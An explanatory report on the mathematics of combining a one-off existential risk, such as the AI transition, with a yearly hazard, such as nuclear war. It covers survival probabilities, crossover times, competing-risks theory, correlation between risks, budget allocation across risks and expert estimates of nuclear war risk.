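# One-off and yearly existential risks: how they combine over long time horizons

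## One-off risks and risks that recur every year

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A disaster that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. An existential risk is a chance of an existential catastrophe. Researchers study the risks from asteroid strikes, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans, among others. They usually compare these risks by estimating how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe within some period, often the next hundred years.

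The choice of period matters a good deal because humanity faces some of these risks once and others every year. The transition to AI far more capable than humans (the AI transition) is the standard example of a one-off risk. Yearly risks recur for as long as some condition lasts. For example, while several states hold large nuclear arsenals, there is a chance each year that they destroy civilisation for good. A longer period includes more of the yearly risk but no more of the one-off risk.

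A commenter on Eli Lifland's Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) agreed with its broad argument but thought it understated the risk from nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that AI is a one-off risk, because at some point it will kill us, fix everything, or leave the world in a new equilibrium, whereas nuclear and other advanced weapons remain a threat for as long as technological civilisation lasts. An assessment that stops at 2100 therefore leaves out most of the time in which those weapons could do damage.

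That is correct, but it doesn't establish which risk is larger. If the yearly risk is small enough, it could take a hundred thousand years to add up to as much as a large one-off risk. And if AI did "fix everything", it would presumably remove the risk from nuclear weapons too.

### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds human ability. A state risk comes with being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts, while a step risk comes with moving from one condition to another. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020) but calls step risks "transition risks". A plainer name for them is "one-off risks". The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction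 but cites mentions of it that predate his book, such as a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead.

An asteroid strike is an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. The risk from the first superintelligence, by contrast, begins when somebody starts to build or deploy it. How large that risk is depends on things like how well the builders understand the system and how much control they keep, and it makes no difference in itself whether the date is 2035 or 2055.

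This is why acting sooner reduces yearly risks but usually not one-off risks. Suppose a family living on a flood plain plans to move to a house across the mountains. Every winter on the plain carries some chance of drowning, so moving a year sooner spares them one winter's risk. They face the danger of the drive over the pass only once, and going a year sooner doesn't make it safer. Driving faster may well make it more dangerous. If the family could use another winter to fit better brakes, they would have a reason to wait, which they would have to weigh against the risk of flooding.

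The forum entry makes the same point more carefully. There are *pro tanto* reasons to reduce state risks as soon as possible, meaning reasons that count in favour of speed but that other considerations can outweigh. For step risks, there is no presumption about when to begin the transition or how long to take over it. The right timing depends on what people would do with the extra time. If safety work lowers the one-off risk at some yearly rate k, delay has some benefit. Delay doesn't help if k is zero, and it can do harm if more reckless builders take over the project.

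The entry also concludes that most existential risk comes from moving to new conditions rather than staying in old ones, but this inference looks much weaker. It rests on the premises that natural risks tend to be state risks, that man-made risks tend to be step risks, and that man-made risks account for far more of the total on Ord's estimates. But nuclear weapons are man-made, and the danger from them lasts as long as the arsenals do. The argument also relies on estimates for roughly the next century. Over a thousand years, exposure to every persisting state risk would be ten times greater, while the one-off risks would stay the same. Transitions could therefore account for most of the risk up to the year 2100 but not up to the year 3000, even if every individual risk had been estimated correctly.

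The boundary between one-off and yearly risks is also not sharp. A transition that lasts for decades, with a new chance of disaster in each decade, starts to resemble an ongoing condition. And if a transition ends in a "new equilibrium", that equilibrium will have its own yearly risk.

### How a yearly chance adds up

We can compare the two kinds of risk using the hazard rate and the survival probability. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given year, provided that none has happened before. This condition is needed because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that T years pass without an existential catastrophe. The total risk over those T years is 1 − S(T).

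Take a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per year, purely as an illustration. The chance of getting through the first year is 0.999. To get through two years, humanity has to survive the first and then survive the second, which has a chance of 0.999 × 0.999. Each further year multiplies the result by 0.999 again, so that for any constant hazard

S(T) = (1 − λ)^T

For small hazards this is almost exactly e^(−λT), where e ≈ 2.718, which is often easier to work with. The table shows results for λ = 0.001 (author's own arithmetic). Its second column gives the simple sum of the yearly chances.

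| Horizon T | Yearly chances added up | Survival probability S(T) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 10% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 500 years | 50% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 years | 100% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 years | 500% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Adding up a yearly risk of one in 1,000 gives nearly the right total over a decade or a century. Over a millennium it gives certain catastrophe, when the chance of survival is better than one in three. If 10,000 copies of the world each ran this risk, about ten would be lost in the first year. By the thousandth year only about 3,700 would remain, and fewer than four would be lost each year. The risk to each surviving world would be the same, but there would be fewer worlds left to lose. Addition overstates the total because it applies the yearly risk to all 10,000 worlds every year, including those already lost.

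People sometimes express the same hazard as a lifespan. A commenter on another forum post, *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects*, observed that a 0.1% yearly risk gives humanity an expected 1,000 years. This figure (in general, 1/λ) is the average over all the imaginary worlds, and a minority of very long-lived worlds raises it. Half of the worlds are gone by about year 693 (author's own arithmetic). A world that has survived 900 years can still expect another 1,000, because under a constant λ the past doesn't affect the next year's risk.

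It also follows that no constant yearly hazard above zero, however small, allows survival for ever. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy*, a forum post about escaping the nuclear age, applies this to war, arguing that a technical or political accident will happen sooner or later if the risk doesn't fall over time. This is mathematically true of any constant risk, but the time it takes varies enormously. At a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,000, the total risk reaches 63% in a thousand years. At 1 in a million, reaching 63% takes a million years, and the risk over the first thousand is only about 0.1%. Catastrophe is "inevitable" in both cases, but someone who cares about the next few centuries should react very differently to them.

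A one-off risk of size p does not compound over time. It contributes the same p to any horizon long enough to include the transition. If p were 10%, again only as an illustration, it would roughly equal the risk from a century of the yearly hazard in the table and be far below the risk from a millennium of it.

If the world left the dangerous condition after 50 years instead of 100, and the hazard then dropped to zero, the total state risk would fall from 9.5% to 4.9% (author's own arithmetic).

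### Nuclear war and existential catastrophe are different events

In these formulas, λ is the yearly chance of an *existential catastrophe*, which is easy to confuse with the much larger yearly chance of a nuclear war. To get λ for nuclear war, one has to multiply the yearly chance of a war by the chance that such a war would permanently end humanity's prospects.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% per year and that one in a hundred such wars would cause an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 0.01% per year. Over a century, the chance of at least one war would be about 63%, while the chance of an existential catastrophe through war would be about 1% (author's own arithmetic, which ignores how a first war might change the odds of a second). Using the 63% figure in the comparison with AI would overstate the existential risk from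 nuclear war more than sixtyfold.

The forum commenter had noticed a confusion of this sort. The probability of nuclear war in Lifland's post seemed to come from one of two sources, one on the chance that a state's nuclear attack kills someone in Russia and the other on the chance of extinction through nuclear war, both around 0.01% per year. The commenter's complaint implies that the chance of *a nuclear war* must be well above either figure, so neither can stand in for it.

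The commenter's version of the puzzle needs the same care, because it measured disasters by lives lost. The commenter thought the great majority of expected deaths would come from catastrophes that humanity survives. If so, that is an excellent reason to worry about nuclear war, but it does very little to raise λ. A war that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be among the worst events in history, but it would add nothing to the total risk in the table. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy* leaves a similar gap. It claims that sustained nuclear risk would make technological civilisation short-lived, but to count this as an existential risk, one would also need to show that the survivors could never build another.

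### The assumptions that decide the answer

People who accept the same arithmetic disagree about the sizes of p and λ. Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting for AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on his book, summarises an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that some stage between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard to pass, since otherwise we should see signs of others who had passed it. If the hard stage lies ahead of us, ordinary existence at our level of technology may be deadlier than our short record suggests. But the hard stage could equally lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, so the argument gives some reason to doubt that λ is low without providing another estimate.

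The comparison also depends heavily on the probability s that the transition, at date τ, ends the yearly hazard. If s is close to 1, the nuclear hazard lasts only until τ, and the commenter's "whole of the future" shrinks to a few decades. If s is close to zero, the hazard continues after τ and the commenter's point stands. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy* divides the ways out of nuclear danger into social development that gradually lowers the risk and a sudden technological rescue. In the second case, people accept the one-off risk in order to end the yearly one, so it is odd to rank the two against each other.

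The table assumes that λ is constant, but the risk from nuclear weapons clearly varies from year to year. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026), an essay on AI and nuclear war, says that the Yom Kippur War raised the danger slightly and the Cuban Missile Crisis raised it sharply, and that each time it later subsided without disappearing. Temporary swings like these make surprisingly little difference to the formula's result. Nine quiet years at 0.05% and one crisis year at 0.55% give almost exactly the same ten-year survival probability as ten years at a steady 0.1% (author's own arithmetic). A lasting change in λ matters more. Ord expects the present period of high risk to end within a few centuries, because humanity will either learn restraint or succumb. *The discount rate is not zero*, another forum post, argues that the long-run rate of catastrophe will stay above zero: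 present threats linger, people keep the ability to create new ones, and the barriers to using them keep falling. If Ord is right, most of the table's lower rows describe a danger that will not have time to accumulate.

The same post uses "discount rate" for the rate of catastrophe, on the grounds that future lives should count for less only insofar as they may never exist. Since λ already includes that chance, it should not be counted again in ρ, the rate of pure time preference, at which later value counts for less merely because it is later. Many philosophers would set ρ at zero. Even a low rate has a large effect over these horizons. At 1% per year, a loss a century away counts for 37% of the same loss today, and a loss a thousand years away for about one part in 21,000 (this report's calculation). Anyone who discounts at that rate can largely ignore nuclear risk in the distant future,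 while an AI transition twenty years away keeps about four-fifths of its weight.

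## How a one-off risk and a yearly hazard add up

Suppose that humanity goes through the AI transition at the very start of a period, with a chance p of existential catastrophe, and also faces a yearly hazard λ from nuclear war throughout. Assume for now that the two risks are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the other. To reach year T without a catastrophe, humanity has to get through the transition, which has a chance of 1 − p, and then through T years of the hazard, which has a chance of e^(−λT). The chance of doing both is

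S(T) = (1 − p)e^(−λT)

and the total risk is one minus that.

Adding the two risks together overstates the total, just as adding the yearly chances of a single hazard does. Suppose there are 10,000 copies of the world, with p at 10% and λ at 1 in 1,000. The transition ends 1,000 of them. A century of the hazard then ends 9.5% of the remaining 9,000, or about 856, so the total risk is 18.6%. Adding 10% to 9.5% gives 19.5%, which is too high because it also counts nuclear war in the 1,000 worlds that AI has already ended. The error is small here but grows with the risks. For a one-off risk of 60% and a thousand years of the same hazard, addition gives 123%.

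Logarithms do add. Taking them on both sides gives

−ln S(T) = −ln(1 − p) + λT

For p = 10%, the first term on the right is 0.105, the same amount that 105 years at a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per year add to the second term. The transition therefore reduces the chance of survival by the same factor as 105 years of that hazard.

The table gives the total risk for p = 10% at three illustrative hazards (author's own arithmetic).

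| Yearly hazard λ | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.1% | 10.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.9% | 18.6% | 66.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.6% | 66.9% | 99.996% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the formula depends on λ and T only through their product, so a hazard ten times smaller adds the same risk over a period ten times as long. In the top row, the one-off risk makes up nearly all of the total after a thousand years and about half after ten thousand. In the bottom row, it makes up about half after a century and matters very little after a few thousand years.

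### How long the yearly hazard takes to catch up

The state risk on its own, with the transition left out, is 1 − e^(−λT). The crossover time is the horizon at which this equals p. Setting the two equal gives e^(−λT) = 1 − p, and therefore

T = −ln(1 − p)/λ

With p at 10%, the crossover comes after about 10,500 years if λ is 1 in 100,000, after 1,050 years if it is 1 in 10,000, and after 105 years if it is 1 in 1,000 (author's own arithmetic). Dividing p by λ is a good shortcut when p is small, and here it gives 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years. The shortcut is less accurate when p is large. If p is 50% and λ is 1 in 10,000, it gives 5,000 years, but the correct answer is about 6,900.

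Disagreements about λ can easily matter more than disagreements about p. Raising p from 5% to 20% delays the crossover by a factor of about 4.4. For an event that has never happened, two people could plausibly disagree about λ by a factor of 100, and their estimates of the crossover would then also differ by a factor of 100. One might think that nuclear war overtakes AI within about a human lifetime, and the other that it takes longer than all of recorded history.

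The formula also assumes that the hazard continues unchanged. If a successful transition ended the hazard, the state risk could exceed p only if the transition were further away than the crossover time.

### When the transition comes later

Now put the transition in year τ instead of at the start. Humanity has to survive τ years of the hazard, then the transition, then the remaining T − τ years:

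S(T) = e^(−λτ) × (1 − p) × e^(−λ(T − τ)) = (1 − p)e^(−λT)

The date has dropped out. As long as the horizon includes the transition, and p and λ stay the same whenever it happens, moving it makes no difference to the total risk. (For a horizon that ends before τ, only the hazard counts.)

The date does affect which catastrophe comes first. AI can come first only if nuclear war has not already ended the world, so its chance of being first is p·e^(−λτ). The next table splits the total risk over 1,000 years, with p at 10% and λ at 1 in 1,000 (author's arithmetic).

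| Date of transition τ | War, before the transition | AI, at the transition | War, after the transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 56.9% | 66.9% |
| Year 50 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 66.9% |
| Year 500 | 39.3% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 66.9% |

AI is equally dangerous in the top and bottom rows. The figure in the AI column is 39% lower after a 500-year delay because nuclear war ends that share of worlds before they can build AI. If people also used the delay to make AI safer, p would fall, and that would be a real gain.

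Nobody knows τ, of course. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that the transition arrives at a constant yearly rate μ, just as catastrophe arrives at the rate λ. In any year before either has happened, the chance of the transition is about μ and the chance of catastrophe about λ, so the chance that the transition comes first is

μ/(μ + λ)

The chance that AI is the first cause of catastrophe is p times the chance that humanity reaches the transition. If μ is 5% per year, which makes the average wait 20 years, and λ is 1 in 1,000 per year, humanity has a 98% chance of reaching the transition (author's own arithmetic). A fixed date 20 years away gives almost the same answer.

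The two methods give different results when the wait is long. If μ is also 1 in 1,000, the average wait is 1,000 years and humanity has a 50% chance of reaching the transition. With a fixed date 1,000 years away, the chance is only 37%. Uncertainty about the date raises the chance because many of the possible dates are early, when little risk has accumulated. A constant μ is a crude assumption, since it makes next year the most likely year for the transition and doesn't allow for technical progress to bring it closer. For waits of a few decades and hazards of 1 in 1,000 or less, though, the two methods give nearly the same result.

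### Which cause strikes first, and what removing one would save

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death, has a theory of "competing risks" for cases in which several causes could produce the event. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man who has died of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. "The risk of dying of prostate cancer within five years" can therefore mean two things. The crude risk is the chance that he dies of it in the actual world, where heart disease may kill him first. The net risk is the chance that he would die of it if nothing else could kill him.

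The AI transition has a crude risk of p·e^(−λτ) and a net risk of p. Nuclear war has a net risk of 1 − e^(−λT) over a horizon T, and its crude risk is the sum of the two war columns in the table above.

*Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence*, a study based on a Canadian screening programme, gives the general method for calculating a crude risk in its appendix. The method multiplies the hazard from the cause in question at each moment by the chance of having survived every cause up to then, and adds up the results over time. A one-off risk enters this calculation as a single spike in the hazard at τ.

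Crude risks add up exactly to the total risk, which makes them convenient for dividing the total among causes. But *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) also points out that raising the rate of one cause necessarily lowers the crude risks of the others. A drug that gave men fatal heart attacks would lower their crude risk of dying from prostate cancer, and a more dangerous nuclear stand-off would lower the crude risk of an AI catastrophe. Young and colleagues therefore separate a treatment's total effect on a disease, which includes its effects through other causes of death, from its direct effect, which is the effect it would have if those other causes were eliminated.

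People also consider their risk of death from any cause, and the equivalent for humanity, total existential risk, matters most here. According to the EA Forum's *Total existential risk* entry, comparisons between existential risks normally assume that the catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity, since each would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value. If so, it doesn't much matter which one happens. The entry allows for exceptions, such as a catastrophe that creates suffering on an astronomical scale. It also notes that AI can help humanity reach its potential as well as endanger it, and a measure of risk alone omits that benefit.

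Anyone deciding what to work on can therefore best compare causes by how much the overall chance of survival would rise if each were removed. That increase can be very different from the share of cases in which that cause strikes first. The table shows the chance of survival with p at 10%, λ at 1 in 1,000 and the transition at the start (author's own arithmetic).

| Horizon | Both risks present | One-off risk removed | Yearly hazard removed |
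|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 81.4% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 years | 33.1% | 36.8% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0041% | 0.0045% | 90.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

Over a century, removing either risk raises the chance of survival by almost the same amount. Over a thousand years, AI is still the first cause of catastrophe in 10% of worlds, but making it safe raises survival by only 3.7 percentage points, because nuclear war ends most of the worlds this saves before the thousand years are up. Removing the yearly hazard of nuclear war raises survival by 56.9 points. With no limit on the horizon, the chance of survival is zero even if p is removed, but removing λ raises it to 1 − p.

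This remains true even if AI is more likely than nuclear war to end humanity. If p is 60%, AI does so in 60% of worlds, and nuclear war can do so in at most the other 40%. But if the yearly hazard lasts for ever, making AI perfectly safe still leaves the long-run chance of survival at zero, while ending the hazard raises it to 40%, even with the AI risk unchanged.

Removing a p of 10% still makes survival to any given date about 11% more likely, and it raises the average time before catastrophe from 900 years to 1,000. People alive in those extra years would presumably be glad of them. The zero in the bottom row also depends entirely on the hazard never ending, which is a very strong assumption.

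In general, removing the one-off risk raises the probability of survival by p·e^(−λT), and removing the yearly hazard raises it by (1 − p)(1 − e^(−λT)). These gains are equal when e^(−λT) = 1 − p, which is again the crossover time. Removing the one-off risk helps more before the crossover, and removing the hazard helps more after it. The hazard becomes the more likely first cause of catastrophe slightly later than the crossover. With the figures in the table, this happens after about 118 years rather than 105, because the AI risk comes first and is counted as the cause even if nuclear war would have followed.

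The separate gains also add up to less than the gain from removing both risks. Over a thousand years, the separate gains are 3.7 and 56.9 points, or 60.6 in total, while removing both risks raises survival by 66.9 points. The other 6.3 points come from worlds in which AI would have caused a catastrophe and nuclear war would have caused one later, so they survive only if both risks are removed.

Some statisticians distrust calculations that remove a cause. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* argues that imagining a world without the competing events is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. Here, "removing the risk from AI" could mean building AI safely or never building it. Both set p to zero in the formula, but their outcomes would be very different if safe AI also ended the nuclear hazard.

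### When the same worlds are prone to both

All of this assumes that the risks are independent. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that if causes of death are independent, one can convert the observed hazard from one cause into the chance of dying from it in a hypothetical world without the others. If they are not independent, the result of the same calculation is not the probability of any event.

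Data can't settle whether the assumption holds, either. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) describes a theorem that every set of correlated causes has an independent counterpart with exactly the same cause-specific hazard rates. Even a medical researcher with records of when thousands of people died, and of what, couldn't tell the two apart from those records. We have no such records for existential catastrophes, so any view about correlation has to come from reasoning about how the catastrophes would happen.

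As an example, suppose risk A is 10% and risk B is 30% over some fixed period. The table compares three ways they could be related (author's own arithmetic).

| Relation between the risks | Total risk | Fall in total if A is removed | Fall in total if B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 7 points | 27 points |
| Fully correlated | 30% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Mutually exclusive | 40% | 10 points | 30 points |

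Full correlation here means that every world prone to A is also prone to B. Removing A saves no worlds, because B would end them all anyway. If the risks are mutually exclusive, no world is prone to both, so B ends none of the worlds saved from A, and adding the two risks gives the right total.

The total varies only between 30% and 40%, but the benefit of removing A varies between zero and 10 points. Similarly, if there is a 10% one-off risk from AI and a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per year for a thousand years, the total risk is between 63% and 73% whatever the correlation. Making AI safe could reduce that total by anywhere from zero to 10 points, or by 3.7 points if the risks are independent. A rough idea of the correlation is therefore enough for estimating the total risk, but not for choosing between projects.

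Toby Ord discusses the combination of risks in chapter 6 and Appendix D of *The Precipice*. He expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", according to the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. He suggests testing any conclusion by assuming first that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated. The notes ask whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. Probably no one can, but if a project looks worthwhile in all three rows of a table like the one above, its supporters don't need to know which row is true.

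Some conditions make several risks worse at once, which is one reason to expect positive correlation. Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other. Hostility between great powers makes nuclear war more likely, and it may also make their governments more inclined to rush AI development.

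Shared uncertainty can have a similar effect. A forum reader asked Jonas, who had written about the mathematics of comparing risks, whether it was reasonable to treat uncertainties about existential risks as independent. The reader pointed out that some uncertainties, such as the chance of recovery after civilisation collapses, affect several risks. Jonas replied that the uncertainties would often be independent. The reader's example is strong for nuclear war and pandemics, since both could kill most people and leave the survivors to rebuild. It seems weaker for nuclear war and AI, because the chance of rebuilding has a large effect on λ but little to do with whether people can control a system more capable than they are.

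Correlation can also make changes in the hazard rate misleading. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careful, with a one-off risk of 2% and a yearly hazard of 0.02%, and half are reckless, with a one-off risk of 50% and a yearly hazard of 0.2%. The transition ends half of the reckless worlds but only 2% of the careful ones, so the average hazard just afterwards is 0.08%. If AI were perfectly safe, all the reckless worlds would survive, and the average hazard would be 0.11% (author's own arithmetic). Safe AI would seem to have made nuclear war more dangerous, even though the hazard in each world hadn't changed. Young and colleagues point out that a treatment in a medical trial changes who is still alive, so a later difference in hazards generally can't be read as an effect of the treatment. Comparing the chance of survival to a given date avoids this problem.

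When risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more so, Ord recommends that the world divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a critical-writing challenge, calls his mathematics of combining risks "very solid" but objects that he doesn't justify this principle. Ord credits it to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which states it only as a conjecture. "Contribution" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a risk's probability or the amount by which removing it would lower the total. In the two-risk example, B is three times as likely as A, but if the two are independent, removing B lowers the total risk by nearly four times as much as removing A.

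### How people divide money among risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks and tested whether people divide it that way. In their model, each risk i has a current survival chance s_i, and each unit spent on it raises that chance by a fixed amount a_i, its "addressability". The best division maximises the product of the survival chances.

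Their rule follows from looking at the next dollar. Spending it on risk i raises that risk's survival chance from s_i to s_i + a_i, which multiplies overall survival by 1 + a_i/s_i. The dollar does most good where a_i/s_i is highest, or equivalently where s_i/a_i is lowest. Elga and colleagues call this second ratio the "complacency" of the risk. As money flows to the least complacent risk, its survival chance rises and its complacency rises with it, until it draws level with the next one. From then on, the money should keep the two level, until they catch up with a third or the budget runs out. If k risks end up with funding, each of them receives

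v_i = B/k + (c̄ − c_i)

where B is the budget, c_i is the starting complacency of the risk, and c̄ is the average starting complacency of the k risks. The others get nothing.

Here is an example with a budget of $100 million (author's own arithmetic, with the whole budget as the unit of money).

| Risk | Survival chance now | Rise if it got the whole budget | Complacency | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
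| X | 10% | 50 points | 0.2 | $65 million |
| Y | 30% | 60 points | 0.5 | $35 million |
| Z | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | nothing |

This allocation raises the chance of surviving all three from 1.8% to 13.0%. An even three-way split would raise it to only 9.3%. The same amount of money reduces Y by more percentage points than it reduces X, but X should still get nearly twice as much.

Elga and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% is better than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 9% × 40% = 3.6% with the first improvement and 4% × 80% = 3.2% with the second. The 5-point improvement multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, while the 40-point improvement, which most people would surely prefer at first sight, only doubles it.

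The experiments tested what people do when asked to divide money between risks. American adults recruited online each imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three risks. The instructions gave the chance of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it, and told participants to minimise the chance that any of the three occurred. Each participant received six of 120 different problems. The first experiment, in November 2023, kept the 783 people who completed it and passed an attention check.

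These participants spread their money too evenly. On a measure of dispersion that runs from zero (everything on one risk) to about 1.10 (an even split), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and theirs averaged 1.03. They did send more money to the risks that money could reduce most, but they responded much too little to how likely each disaster was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people weigh survival chance and addressability separately instead of taking their ratio. The weight on survival chance that best matched participants' choices was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the optimal choices. The gap for addressability was much smaller, at 2.39 compared with 2.98.

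A second experiment, in January 2024, presented the information in two new ways, but neither improved people's choices. One group of 797 people saw each option described by how much it raised the chance of avoiding a disaster. Another 492 people also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget would multiply each survival chance, which nearly gives the answer. This factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about 34% of the other group. Even those who passed made the same mistakes.

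The three groups total 2,072 people, a good size for a study of this kind, but none of them were policymakers. Elga and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that money usually achieves less as more of it goes to the same problem, whereas in their task every dollar did as much as the last. Diminishing returns are normally a good reason to spread money around, so participants may have followed a sensible habit in a task where it didn't help. The constant returns also explain why the optimal rule concentrates money so much more than Ord's principle of proportionality does. For independent risks of 10% and 30%, if the whole budget could lower either by 5 points, Ord's principle would give the smaller risk a quarter of the money, and the rule from the experiment would give it nothing.

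Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, so that nobody has to compare the risks one by one.

When Elga presented the study on the EA Forum, a commenter called Vasco objected that its numbers were unrealistic. In the paper's sample problem, the three disasters had chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a chance of survival below 0.1%. Vasco thought the real chance of surviving the near future was close to 100%. Suppose that there are two risks, r₁ and r₂, and that a project lowers them by small amounts d₁ and d₂. Overall survival then rises by approximately

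(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂

If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and the gain is close to d₁ + d₂. People can then compare projects as they naturally do, by the percentage points they take off each risk per dollar. Elga largely agreed and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it is worth about 24% more.

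Vasco's argument is right for the near future, but whether "every risk is low" depends on the time horizon. If the one-off risk p is 10% and the yearly hazard λ is 1 in 1,000, the one-off risk and the state risk are both about 10% over a century, and cutting either by one percentage point raises overall survival by about the same amount. Over a thousand years, the state risk is 63%. Cutting p by a point then raises overall survival by 0.37 points, while cutting the state risk by a point raises it by 0.9, nearly two and a half times as much (author's own arithmetic). Cutting the thousand-year state risk by a point requires lowering λ by less than 3%, but λ has to stay lower for the whole thousand years.

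## Estimating the yearly existential hazard from nuclear weapons

Nobody can measure λ for nuclear weapons directly, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. The usual approach is to break it into steps and estimate each one. Some state has to use nuclear weapons in war. The war has to grow large enough to damage the climate, and with it the world's food supply. The famine then has to kill everyone, or leave survivors who never rebuild. Multiplying the chances gives

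λ = (yearly chance of nuclear war) × (chance that the war causes a global famine) × (chance that the famine ends in extinction or permanent collapse)

Only the chance of war is a yearly rate, and the other two are chances per war. The formula leaves out ways nuclear war could cause an existential catastrophe without famine, which matter later.

There is less evidence for each successive step. Most estimates of the yearly chance of war are within a factor of 50 of each other, even though they cover wars of very different sizes. Estimates of the chance that a global famine would cause human extinction vary much more, by a factor of tens of thousands.

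### The yearly chance of war

The most obvious evidence is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of such use were 1%, there would be a 44% chance of going 81 years without it. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, that figure would be 92% (author's own arithmetic). The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, which shouldn't much sway anyone who already leaned towards the higher one. It is stronger evidence against very high rates, since the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is about 8% at a yearly rate of 3%, and less than 2% at 5%.

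The near misses, however, suggest a higher risk. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides (Bunn, 2026), lists several, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war was one in three. If he was right, that crisis alone contributed an average risk of 0.4% per year over the 81 years (author's own arithmetic). But nobody knows how accurate his guess was, and a crisis that ends peacefully is also some evidence that frightened leaders back down.

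Researchers have therefore asked experts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey and collects the results of earlier ones. The survey's participants were 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on the questions. One of the earlier exercises was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about nuclear war and other catastrophes. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, from the prediction site Metaculus, gives a team of professional forecasters' estimate of the risk for 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

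| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Metaculus professionals, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
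| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| Tournament nuclear experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut the human population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |

The yearly figures for the 2024 survey are the author's own arithmetic and assume a period of 20 years.

The rows describe different events, and the less destructive ones should be more likely. No attack occurred within ten years of the 2005 forecast, but its median estimate gave that outcome an 80% chance, so this is only weak evidence against the forecast.

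Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts' answers in the 2024 survey ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or 0.05% to 1% per year. Fifty of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that was incoherent or contradicted their written reasons, though these answers made up fewer than 5% of the forecasts. Estimates can differ even more on narrower questions. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London, and their highest estimate was four million times their lowest.

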